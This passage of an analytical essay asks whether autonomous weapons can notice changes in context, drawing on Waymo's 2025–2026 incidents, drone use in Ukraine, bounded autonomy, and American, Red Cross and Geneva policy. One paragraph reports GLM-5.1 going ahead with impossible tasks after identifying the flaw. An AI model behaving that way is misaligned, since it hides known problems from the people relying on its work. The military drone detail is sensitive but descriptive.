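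### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requested confirmation at once that staff fell behind, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service and told its cars to pull over.

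Such a backlog can form quickly. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car asks one question every ten hours, and each answer takes a minute. Two people can keep up. If a power cut makes every car ask a question every ten minutes, the company needs 100 people. A company that staffed for an ordinary week would be overwhelmed when the cars most needed help.

In IMPO's *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage*, Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He also wanted regulators to demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks. The same event can therefore increase the cars' need for help and make that help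 harder to get. In war, an enemy could deliberately create both problems by jamming.

Waymo responded by sending the cars more information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out without requesting help as often. The company supplied this context from outside the car, as an army might transmit news of a ceasefire to its drones.

### Floods and freeways in 2026

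On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas. The software detected water that might be too deep, but the car slowed down and kept going. *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* (Ferrell, 2026) reports that the flood swept it into a creek. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) attributes this to a defect that could make cars on faster roads slow down without stopping. Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from roads that were likely to flood while engineers worked on a permanent correction, which would take longer. But in May, Waymo suspended service in Georgia and Texas because cars were still entering flooded streets.

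Freeways caused more persistent trouble. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, as saying that "the edge cases are different" there when the company began to carry passengers on them in November 2025. Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists 13 occasions in April and May when cars entered construction zones. Six were in Phoenix, five of them on one day, where cars drove past signs for closed ramps. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, where cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In some cases the software failed to recognise the construction zone, and in others it gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

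Waymo took its cars off freeways, updated the software, gave remote staff more ways to help and resumed service on 25 June. On 5 November, three of its cars entered another closed construction zone. The next day, a car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

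Waymo also issued a recall after a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

These cases fit premise 1 well. A service's excellent record on city streets did not show how it would perform when it encountered roads with different hazards. The clusters of incidents also illustrate how errors repeat across a fleet, since cars with the same software made the same mistake at the same roadworks.

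The evidence for premise 2 is mixed. In the flood, the power cut and the January school-bus case, the software registered that something was unusual, but the flooded car responded too weakly and the other two cases involved problems getting good help quickly. In some of the construction zones, the software did not recognise the change at all. To make machines handle changed conditions, engineers have to improve both detection and response, and the later incidents show that a correction that seems to work may leave related cases unsolved.

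### Cummings on generative AI

Cummings also argues against putting generative AI, such as large language models, in control of weapons. She writes that these models cannot reliably reason about space, do mathematics, apply common sense to physical objects or check their own work. Her paper appeared in 2026, but the studies she cites for these limits date from 2020 to 2024 and test models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard. Her figure of 53 percent accuracy in spatial reasoning comes from a study of models that turn text into pictures, which is a different task from planning an attack.

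Newer models do much better on several of these points, as their results on ARC-AGI-3 and on everyday choices with hidden obstacles showed. Her older sources on mathematics cannot show what current models can do either.

More recent evidence supports Cummings's concern about reliability: GLM-5.1 usually went ahead with impossible tasks even when it had identified the flaw. She also objects that generative models can respond differently to the same input, so a single successful test is less informative. Her evidence no longer supports broad claims about what generative AI cannot do, but a model can have an ability and still use it too inconsistently to be trusted in a weapon.

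### From roads to war

In most ways, driving is an easier test than war. Roads have signs, lane markings and traffic laws, companies can gather data on them in advance, and nearly every road user wants to avoid a crash. The workers who put out the cones near San Francisco were trying to make the closed lane obvious, but an enemy who learned that a drone misread cones would put them where they would cause the most trouble.

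People also find out quickly when a driverless car makes a mistake. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing cars, the school district reports violations, and Waymo monitors its own fleet. Even so, Waymo finished updating its software eight weeks after the first known school-bus incident. If a drone's makers took that long to correct a fault, a month-long mission would be over before they finished. If the drone attacked the wrong trucks while out of contact, they might not know there was a fault to correct.

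A driverless car that misjudges one thing often has another safeguard. Waymo points out that when its cars wrongly passed school buses, their systems for avoiding people still worked. This helps explain how its cars could repeatedly misread situations and still injure few people. A weapon that wrongly classifies a truck as a lawful target has no equivalent protection, because once it attacks, it is supposed to hit the truck.

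Defenders of autonomous weapons can answer that a weapon can avoid harm more easily than a taxi, by holding fire. A taxi has to deal with whatever is in the road, and even stopping can block an ambulance. A drone that hunts vehicles can ignore any truck its software can't clearly identify, usually without endangering bystanders. It could attack only the clearest 1 target in 20 and still be useful. The taxis' record therefore doesn't prove that a weapon would do worse. A drone that held fire whenever its software registered something unusual would avoid the kind of mistake the car made in the flood.

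That rule would not have helped the cars that failed to recognise a construction zone, or those whose software determined that they should drive past a school bus. Likewise, a drone can classify an old army truck as a target with high confidence even though a rescue service now uses it. Holding fire is a better fallback than stopping in traffic, but a drone that is out of contact will hold fire only if its own software detects a reason to.

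## Using the record of the war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides evidence from real weapons used against an enemy who tries to defeat them, but that evidence is much poorer than the taxis' crash reports. Neither army has to disclose how often its drones hit the wrong target, and most public accounts come from manufacturers, soldiers and officials, who may want the technology to sound impressive or frightening.

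News reports also use "fully autonomous" for different arrangements. The table sorts them by who chooses the target and how long the machine acts alone.

| Who chooses | Example | How long the machine acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| A person chooses the target, and software steers the drone to it | Ukrainian drones with the Underdog module | About a minute at most |
| A person chooses the area, and software chooses the object | The Russian strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | The whole flight, with the choice at the end |
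| Software chooses both the area and the object | No confirmed case | Unknown |

### Why jamming favours autonomy

The pilot of an ordinary attack drone relies on two radio links, one for sending commands and one for receiving video. Jammers flood those frequencies with noise, which can make the drone crash. *Ukranian Drones*, a copy of a New York Times report from around the start of 2026, describes how jammers became standard around command bunkers, artillery and other valuable targets. As these and other defences spread, piloted drones succeeded less often.

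Engineers responded to jamming with terminal guidance, software that steers a weapon over the last stretch to a target a person has already chosen. Near Borysivka, Russian jammers had stopped two piloted drones from reaching a warehouse where a Russian drone team was thought to be hiding. On the third attempt, a Ukrainian pilot used a Bumblebee, an AI-guided drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. He selected the building on his screen and flipped a switch. The Bumblebee lost its radio link on the way down but still hit the building, though it was unclear whether the explosion harmed anyone inside.

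Jamming of satellite signals has also encouraged the use of drones that navigate without them. Russia's V2U attack drone finds its way by comparing its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia chose this method because Ukraine disrupts satellite signals so effectively, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. A computer the size of a credit card can now do this matching. American Tomahawk cruise missiles navigated the same way in the 1980s, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's long-range weapons.

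The study also explains why an army might then let software choose targets. Far behind the front, a drone without a satellite link or a chain of relays can't send video to its operator. It can still attack a building at known coordinates, but it would have to find a moving convoy on its own.

There are reasons besides jamming to add autonomy. Drone pilots have become prime targets, and a pilot who flies one drone at a time often waits more than 20 minutes between launch and attack. A Ukrainian system called Pasika already lets one pilot manage dozens of drones while they take off, travel and hover. Some drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable that keeps the pilot in control, so jamming does not make autonomy inevitable.

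Armies can have good reasons to use autonomous functions that they don't trust much. If a jammed drone would otherwise crash, software that hits its target one time in three is an improvement. The spread of drones with these functions is evidence that they are useful under jamming, but only weak evidence that they could be trusted to choose targets without supervision.

### How well terminal guidance works

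Most of the published figures come from manufacturers. In a pamphlet, the Bumblebee's maker claims more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025, and pilots say they have since flown thousands more. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, makes Underdog, a module that adds terminal guidance to other companies' drones. By the end of 2025, NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules, and software updates had extended the range of the final attack from 400 metres to 2,000. None of these figures shows how often the drones hit their targets. NORDA also kept a list of early successes, including trucks, artillery pieces and a tank, but a hit rate can't be calculated without the misses.

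Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, estimated in a 2025 report that autonomous guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Her estimate covers the battlefield as a whole and does not come from a controlled trial. But technicians, including an officer who introduces new technology in Ukraine's Khartia Brigade, told the New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle, limited and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control.

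Both could be right, because the comparison depends on how much jamming there is. For example, a skilled pilot might hit 80 percent of targets with a working link and none without one, while software might hit 60 percent either way. If jammers break the link in half of all attacks, the pilot's rate falls to 40 percent, below the software's. The pilot does better only if they break it in fewer than a quarter. A hit rate for terminal guidance therefore means little without the conditions in which it was measured, as we would expect from premise 1.

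NORDA's demonstration for the New York Times shows how many difficulties a test can leave out. An unarmed drone repeatedly chased a black SUV along farm roads and closed in on it whatever the driver did. But it was daylight, the car was slow and alone, there were no decoys, and no branches or power lines were in the way. The test doesn't show how the software would perform in fog or at night, or whether it would stay with the right vehicle in traffic. The manufacturers' totals don't provide the missing information.

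It is also unclear how common such drones are. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons expert at the University of Notre Dame, writes in Salon that there are no reliable estimates, but that drones with autonomous functions seem to be only a small percentage of the millions used in the war. She describes a November 2025 attack in which a Ukrainian drone lost its link and then guided itself to what was probably a Russian tank.

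Interceptors that hunt other drones have an easier task, since few civilians fly at the height of an attack drone. JL (2026), introducing a New York Times report in *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*, credits AI-driven systems with destroying dozens of Russian drones. These systems succeeded at the same kind of work the ship's gun has done for decades.

Terminal guidance hardly tests premise 2. A person has just looked at the target and chosen it, so the software only has to keep following that object and doesn't have to determine whether attacking it is lawful.

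### The V2U and its missing radio

According to McAuliffe, Russia reportedly fielded a weapon called the V2U in early 2025. Ukrainian analysts found a small Nvidia computer that can run AI software in its wreckage, and the versions they recovered in late 2025 no longer had the external communications equipment an operator would need. McAuliffe concludes that the V2U is configured to select and attack targets by itself after launch.

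The missing equipment is good evidence that nobody could supervise the drone, but weaker evidence that the software chose the target, because a drone with no antenna could follow a programmed route. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian account of a New York Times investigation, makes this point but adds that such a drone would not need an Nvidia computer. The computer isn't conclusive evidence either, since Ukrainian experts told the Times that some V2U tests involved only terminal guidance. They also said the V2U's self-targeting tests began a few months before May 2026, about a year after the drone reportedly entered service. Early V2Us may therefore have carried a suitable computer before Russia used it to choose targets.

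People still decide roughly where a V2U drone goes, because they have to load photographs of the terrain before it flies. Wreckage can't show how accurate the drone is. An investigator can find out what it carried and sometimes what it hit, but not which vehicles it detected and didn't attack on the way.

The same caution applies to a newer Russian drone, the Shahed MS001. According to Tom's Hardware, a Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, described it on LinkedIn as a "digital predator" that identifies targets on its own. The Nvidia computer he listed among its parts makes this possible, but does not prove that the drone has done it in combat.

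### The claim of June 2026

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers for the first time, supposedly in a test two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces the claim to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. In his account, ten drones near the contested town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers without anyone approving the attacks.

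The claim rests on his word. Ukraine's government has not confirmed it and officially does not field such weapons. Drones that operate without a data link may also leave no video or operator logs to check. McAuliffe mentions reports that the drones were preprogrammed, which raises doubt about whether they selected their targets.

Even if the account is accurate, the drones may not have had to judge much. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) says the drones in the test were set to destroy anything in a given area. If so, whoever chose the area had already decided that anything in it could be attacked. A drone that could only detect people would have performed perfectly if everyone there was an enemy soldier, but nothing in its instructions would have stopped it from attacking a farmer who walked in or a soldier who tried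 to surrender.

Firmer evidence of a later, similar test came in July 2026, when Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, said that Ukraine had tested drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that choose their own targets without a radio connection. He said that they had attacked fuel depots and military equipment and killed no civilians, and that Ukraine had not mass-produced them. A former minister is a better source than a developer on whether a test took place. But a drone without a radio connection can't transmit information about who was near its target, so his statement about civilians depends on whatever other surveillance Ukraine had.

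### The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front. It killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) calls these the first civilian deaths that Ukraine has documented as caused by a Russian drone with an autonomous targeting system.

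Most accounts of the strike come from one New York Times investigation, published in August. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence. The drone was one of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators who examined wreckage from this and other attacks on the city found cameras and Nvidia computers but no antennas. Ukrainian officials said the computer from the July strike was not encrypted, so they could look at its stored pictures of the terrain and code showing which kinds of object it had been trained to recognise, including propane tanks.

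Accounts of the strike differ. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe no human was in the loop, and Homeland Security Newswire says Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that AI had guided the drone "fully autonomously". McAuliffe considers the drone's targeting less autonomous than the V2U's, because people selected the petrol station and the software picked only the final aim point.

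These accounts disagree mainly about what to call the drone. In the New York Times version, operators programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software looked for an object to hit, probably the propane tanks. Nobody could intervene after launch, so the drone operated fully autonomously in Scharre's sense. Whether it was an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's Directive depends on what counts as the target. If the target was a propane tank, the software selected it, but if it was the whole petrol station, people had selected it before launch and the software only decided which part to hit.

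Some of the facts are also uncertain. Reporters photographed Nvidia modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. But Meduza notes that the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians, and the description of its code comes from Ukrainian officials. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, Bondar said the strike would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings hold up.

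If they do, the case counts against the drone's reliability but reveals little about its ability to understand context. The drone failed at navigation, hitting a wall on its way to the petrol station. Had it worked perfectly, it would have blown up propane tanks in an inhabited city, as its operators intended. Ukrainian officials say Russia's tests in Zaporizhzhia have targeted fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military recruitment centres. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone as a preprogrammed tool that had learned in virtual reality to follow certain objects. He described nothing that would make it turn away because a student was standing nearby.

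The strike and Fedorov's statement together are strong evidence that some armies would use a weapon that picks its own targets. Both sides appear to have done so, at least in tests, before the technology was reliable.

### Making up for errors with numbers

Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN suggest why an army might not wait. They argue that even if the algorithms are wrong 25 percent of the time, the large number of cheap drones makes up for it. The 25 percent is hypothetical, but the reasoning is sound when the error is missing the target. If each drone misses a quarter of the time, independently of the others, two drones sent at the same target will hit it at least once in about 94 percent of cases.

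Launching an inaccurate weapon in large numbers can make it effective for the army that uses it, but also more dangerous to everyone else, because wrongful attacks add up. If 1,000 drones each choose one target and a quarter of them choose wrongly, they attack 250 wrong targets, and sending another 1,000 would double that. A drone's military success therefore does not show whether it meets a standard for wrongful attacks.

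### Whether long-endurance weapons have appeared

At the start of 2026 the New York Times judged that autonomous weapons with long endurance, high flexibility and the ability to sort, rank and pursue several kinds of target without human action "have yet to appear". The Khartia officer compared the work ahead to climbing the stairs of the Empire State Building and said engineers were on the first floor. Transformer was still quoting the Times's judgement in March.

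Part of it now looks dated, because the July strike and the Crimean tests suggest that some drones can choose an object without human action. The code from Zaporizhzhia reportedly covered more than one kind of target. According to tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju*, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said in June that both sides were in the early stages of testing software in combat that chooses a target and decides to attack.

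The judgement was about a combination of abilities, though, and no confirmed case has all of them. Beskrestnov expected systems to rank targets by priority in the near future. In August, Steckler found that drones were becoming more autonomous but still needed significant involvement from pilots. Later in the year, Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN thought that Russian systems were one step from full autonomy and that the necessary hardware and software already existed. But the step they mean is removing the operator who confirms a target in a set area, and a drone without that operator could still be limited to flying for half an hour and looking for two kinds of truck.

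Endurance has changed least during the war. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert said complete autonomy was premature even for a drone that flies 200 kilometres by itself, because an error on the way could make it a threat to friendly forces or civilians. That flight would take two hours at 100 kilometres an hour.

### A minute at a time

The drone in the month-long mission would have to choose well for far longer than any weapon in this record. At 70 miles an hour, about the top speed of a small attack quadcopter, Underdog's 2,000 metres take 64 seconds. A month is about 40,000 times as long. The Zaporizhzhia drone was alone for longer, but at 60 miles an hour it would have taken about nine minutes to fly in from the front, plus the time it took to reach the front from its launch site.

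If all 50,000 Underdog modules had flown for the full 64 seconds, they would have accumulated about 37 days of flying under software control. Like one-day test flights, these short flights can't substitute for a month-long mission, because each one starts afresh with a target that a pilot has just checked.

Selecting targets is also easier at the front because most civilians have left the land closest to the fighting. A high proportion of the possible targets there are lawful, so even a crude detector will mostly select lawful ones. A weapon with a good record at the front could therefore still perform very badly in a town to which people were returning.

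The record doesn't prove the sceptics right either. It contains no confirmed case of a weapon that operated alone for weeks and attacked wrongly because it missed a change in context, because no army is known to have sent one on such a mission. In the 64 seconds after a pilot lets go of the controls, a ceasefire is very unlikely to begin and a truck is unlikely to change owners, so such short flights barely test whether a weapon would notice such changes. The closest thing to a test would be a drone that stayed over an inhabited area for days while independent observers recorded what it did and didn't attack.

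## Limiting where, when and against what a weapon may act

Militaries already restrict most weapons that choose their own targets. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), they generally use such weapons only against objects like missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians. Many of the weapons stay in one place, and almost all have human operators who supervise them and can step in. Mines are the exception, because militaries have used them far more freely and done terrible harm to civilians.

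This practice supports the critics' reply to premise 4, that people can do much of the noticing beforehand. If people choose the place, period and kind of target, the machine has little context left to judge, so its weakness at noticing change matters less.

### Bounded autonomy

Schraagen's version of the reply starts from a strict definition of autonomy by David Kaber, another human-factors researcher. Kaber calls a system autonomous only if it has three properties to a high degree in a particular setting. If it lacks the third, self-governance, he calls it automated. The ship's gun works at sea and needs no help in the conditions it was built for, but it is not autonomous by Kaber's definition because it doesn't set its own goals. According to Kaber, no current system is autonomous outside known and static environments.

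Schraagen thinks that an all-or-nothing definition leaves too little to discuss, so he relaxes each property.

| Property | Kaber's full version | Schraagen's bounded version |
|---|---|---|
| Viability | The system keeps its basic functions going in its surroundings | It keeps up a limited set of functions for a shorter time |
| Independence | It performs without help from others | It depends on settings that people chose during targeting and on the limits of its mission |
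| Self-governance | It sets its own goals and strategy | It pursues goals that people set, using what it learned in controlled training and a running model of its surroundings |

Schraagen bases bounded autonomy on the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality. Simon argued that people cannot weigh every option in a complex world, so they build a simplified model of their situation and act sensibly within it. In Schraagen's account, a weapon likewise acts autonomously only within a simplified model of the world. A drone with bounded autonomy might search a mapped area for two models of tank, for six hours in daylight. It could choose its own search path but could not add trucks to its list of targets.

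Schraagen then separates two meanings of "autonomy". Platform autonomy is the weapon's ability to select and attack targets once someone has activated it. Mission autonomy belongs to the people who decide what the weapon should do and within which constraints. Hundreds of people may share this work, including designers, testers and targeting staff. Schraagen sees a difference of degree between a guided missile, whose mission usually permits one target, and the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition whose mission permits any radar that meets its criteria.

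### Whether control before launch is enough

Schraagen concludes that people can keep meaningful control over autonomous weapons, because people set the boundaries and the weapon acts only inside them. He is right that control doesn't require a person at the moment of attack. Staff who have weeks to choose a building and enter its coordinates into a cruise missile may control the result better than a tired operator with ten seconds to decide. He also warns, drawing on the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, that a rule requiring full knowledge of the target area and the power to abort would exclude many precision weapons, and so might increase civilian deaths.

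In the same book, the philosopher Linda Eggert objects that control before activation does not remove the need for control afterwards. The weapon picks its target some time after a person programs it. Schraagen replies that anyone who wants control over the Harpy after launch must distrust either its target criteria or its testing. He adds that if a weapon later surprises its users, testers should have found the problem.

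A third possibility is that the criteria were right at launch but wrong by the time of the attack. Suppose a ceasefire begins on the tenth day of the drone's month-long deployment. The drone passed its tests and had no fault for testers to find, it obeys its orders, and every limit was sensible when its commander set it. Schraagen himself writes, in discussing how tests differ from real use, that "surprise is continuous and ever-present".

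His conclusion therefore holds for one kind of control, since people can always decide what a weapon may do. But whether they would still want the weapon to do it depends on how long ago they decided and how fast the situation is changing. Some limits deal with this problem much better than others.

### Area and duration

Suppose an army has confirmed that an area contains no civilians, and that groups of civilians then enter at an average rate of one per 1,000 square-mile-hours. That is one group an hour across 1,000 square miles, or one every 100 hours across ten. If the groups arrive independently, the chance that no civilians have entered an area of A square miles after T hours is e^(−A × T / 1,000).

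| Area | After 1 hour | After 24 hours | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 square miles | 99% | 79% | 0.07% |
| 100 square miles | 90% | 9% | Practically zero |

The rate is invented, but the example of 24 hours over 100 square miles comes from *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Lieber Institute, 2025), by Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer. He points out that a weapon searching for tanks within those limits might find one in an open field or driving through a town. The commander who launched it would not know which, so she could not estimate how many civilians the attack might kill.

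In this model, halving the area helps as much as halving the time, but the two limits fail in different ways. An enemy can hardly interfere with a clock inside a drone. To stay inside an area, the drone has to know where it is, and jammers can block its satellite signal. An enemy who works out where the boundary is can also wait just outside it.

Limiting each flight to a short time means an army has to launch more of them. If each flight lasts six hours and the drone spends two of them travelling, keeping one drone over the area for 30 days takes 180 flights from a base no more than an hour away. But before each launch somebody can check whether the front has moved or a ceasefire has begun, so the time limit also limits how old the human judgement behind an attack can be.

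### Target type

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks and military radars. A bridge, a truck or a phone mast becomes a lawful target only through its use, purpose or location, and can stop being one within hours. The ICRC therefore argues for targets whose legal status is unlikely to change between the weapon's activation and its attack.

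This limit is the best answer to premise 3, because it makes many changes harmless. In the example above, an average of 72 groups of civilians would enter 100 square miles in a month. If a drone that targets trucks has a 1 percent chance of wrongly attacking each group, it has about a 51 percent chance of making at least one wrongful attack. For a weapon that targets radars, the chance per group might be 1 in 100,000, because few civilians carry anything like a military radar. Over the same area and month, its chance of making at least one wrongful attack would be about 0.07 percent.

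A weapon limited to objects that are always military, such as tanks, must ignore much of what an army wants to destroy, including infantry and most supply trucks. Some attacks on those objects would still be unjustified or unwanted. Destroying a tank as it drives through a crowded market could kill more civilians than the military gain justifies, and during a ceasefire the commander no longer wants the tank attacked at all.

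### Keeping civilians out

If an area contains no civilians, a weapon that misidentifies a rock or an abandoned car only wastes ammunition. An army can keep civilians out of the area around a fenced base, and the deep ocean has almost none. In most other places, soldiers have to hold or watch the ground to keep people out, which is difficult if the army is sending a drone because its soldiers can't get there. Declaring an area closed is not enough, because civilians who stay or wander in are still civilians.

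Careful planning can reduce the danger where an army can't keep people out. Trumbull imagines a drone that recognises 99 percent of armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If it detected 30 buses in a day, it would attack three on average. He suggests flying it only at night, keeping it 500 feet from schools, where the buses park, and choosing a smaller warhead. He argues that with these limits, a commander could use a weapon that would otherwise be unacceptable.

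The example shows how much people can achieve without improving the software. But the limits work because testers found the problem with buses and because the buses follow a peacetime timetable. If the authorities evacuate a town, its school buses may drive through the night, full of people and far from any school, and the same limits would then direct the drone towards children instead of keeping it away from them.

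The main objection to bounded autonomy is that people set the limits in advance, assuming that conditions inside them will stay stable, yet civilians can enter an empty zone within an hour. In the model, this is not a serious problem for a brief mission over a small area, which has a 99 percent chance of staying empty for an hour. Armies accept a similar risk with long-range missiles, since people may walk up to a target while the missile is in flight.

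The objection is stronger when the rate changes. If the front collapses and people flee at 100 times the usual rate, the chance that ten square miles stay empty for an hour falls from 99 percent to 37 percent. Fighting is also heavy on such days, which is when an army is most likely to launch its drones. To set a safe limit, a planner has to forecast how people will move, and that forecast is a judgement about context. Bounded autonomy moves the judgement from the machine to the planner, who is better able to make it, but the limit is safe only as long as the forecast is accurate.

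### Stopping or asking when in doubt

A weapon could stop whenever its own software raises an alarm, but the software would sometimes raise false alarms and miss real changes. A permission that expires requires less of the software. For example, a drone might have to receive a coded message every six hours telling it to continue, and otherwise stop attacking and fly home. Its software would only need to detect whether the message had arrived. The drone wouldn't have to transmit anything, so it wouldn't have to reveal its position to receive the message.

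If jammers block the message that renews the weapons' permission to operate, the mission ends safely. But this means an enemy could send the whole fleet home by jamming the signal, and jamming is a large part of why armies want autonomous weapons. Whoever renews the permission needs another source of news about the area, and if a ceasefire begins just after one message, the weapons could keep attacking for nearly six hours. An enemy might also forge the message.

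Permissions that expire after six hours may be the best design available for long missions. But if a person has to renew them for a month, the human judgement involved is the same as for 120 short missions, even though the drone doesn't land in between. The dispute is about a drone that is out of contact for the whole month.

### Three weapons compared

| | Ship's gun | Harpy | Month-long patrol |
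|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Close to the ship | A search area that its users choose | A populated region |
| Time alone | None, since the crew watches | Several hours | 720 hours |
| Targets | Objects approaching at set speeds and angles | Radars that meet set criteria | Enemy vehicles, some of them ordinary trucks |
| Civilians | Seldom in range | Possibly near the radar | Present throughout |
| Who can stop it | The crew | Nobody after launch | Nobody after launch |
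| Greatest age of the human judgement | Seconds | Several hours | A month |

The gun has tight limits and a crew to catch errors that the limits don't prevent. The Harpy has no crew watching it, so its safety depends on its target criteria and short flight. Schraagen accepts that it could harm people near a radar but thinks it would still comply with the laws of war. That seems reasonable if the radar is on a remote hill, but much less so if it is beside a block of flats.

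None of the limits restricts the patrol much. To restrict it more, an army would have to shorten it, move it to an unpopulated area or cut its target list. Sceptics would find it hardest to argue against a month-long patrol that attacked only military radars, since it would rarely attack refugees or farmers by mistake. It could still attack during a ceasefire, or strike a radar that people lived next to.

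### What American policy requires

The Pentagon's Directive limits a weapon to the time frame and area that its commander intended. Scharre (2023) notes that the 2012 version limited only time and that the 2023 version added the limit on area. He also points out that the standard of proof has softened. Testing and training once had to "ensure" that weapons met such requirements, but now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do.

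The 2023 text sets no maximum number of hours or square miles. A commander who intends a drone to patrol a whole province for a month has specified a time frame and an area, so the patrol could satisfy the clause that requires them. Other clauses would be harder to satisfy. Before a weapon enters service, senior officials must verify that someone is monitoring for changes in its operational environment that could contribute to failures. If the intended environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially, the weapon needs a new review. Both rules make people responsible for noticing change, but following them takes months of staff work, so they would not help a drone that is already in the air.

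The Department of Defense exempts some weapons from senior review, including supervised ones that defend bases and crewed ships against incoming missiles. The patrol drone would not qualify, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants the Pentagon to limit these waivers and notes that the Directive does not cover the CIA, which has flown armed drones. Under the Directive's definition, minimising failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

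### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reaches stricter limits because it argues that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, the last moment at which a person can judge whether the attack is lawful. Lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. On the ICRC's view, the commander must be able to answer for every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes. This is demanding even for six hours over a battlefield, and for a month over a populated region it would mean foreseeing how everyone there might behave.

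The ICRC wants a treaty with two bans. The first would cover weapons designed or used to attack people directly. A sensor may have trouble distinguishing a soldier laying down his rifle to surrender from one about to raise it. The second would cover unpredictable weapons, which ICRC (2026) defines as those whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. A drone that kept learning during its mission would probably fall under this ban, since its user could not foresee how its behaviour would change.

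The scope of the second ban depends on the word "sufficiently". Engineers often cannot explain why a neural network labelled a particular image "tank", but after enough tests they can predict how often it will be wrong in similar conditions. If users must be able to explain each choice, the ban covers most machine-learned targeting. If a well-tested error rate is enough, a weapon might be acceptable in the conditions it was tested in but unpredictable outside them, as premise 1 states.

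For weapons outside the two bans, ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* recommends limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and on use where civilians are present, but it does not specify a maximum number of hours or square kilometres. It also calls for effective human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation. This requirement would exclude every fully autonomous weapon, however short its mission. Read strictly, it would also exclude the Harpy, which suggests that the ICRC does not expect limits set in advance to be enough.

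### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States could have begun turning such limits into law at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any one of those three countries could block the plan.

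The talks ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts has two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, Anews reports. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one (ICRC, 2026).

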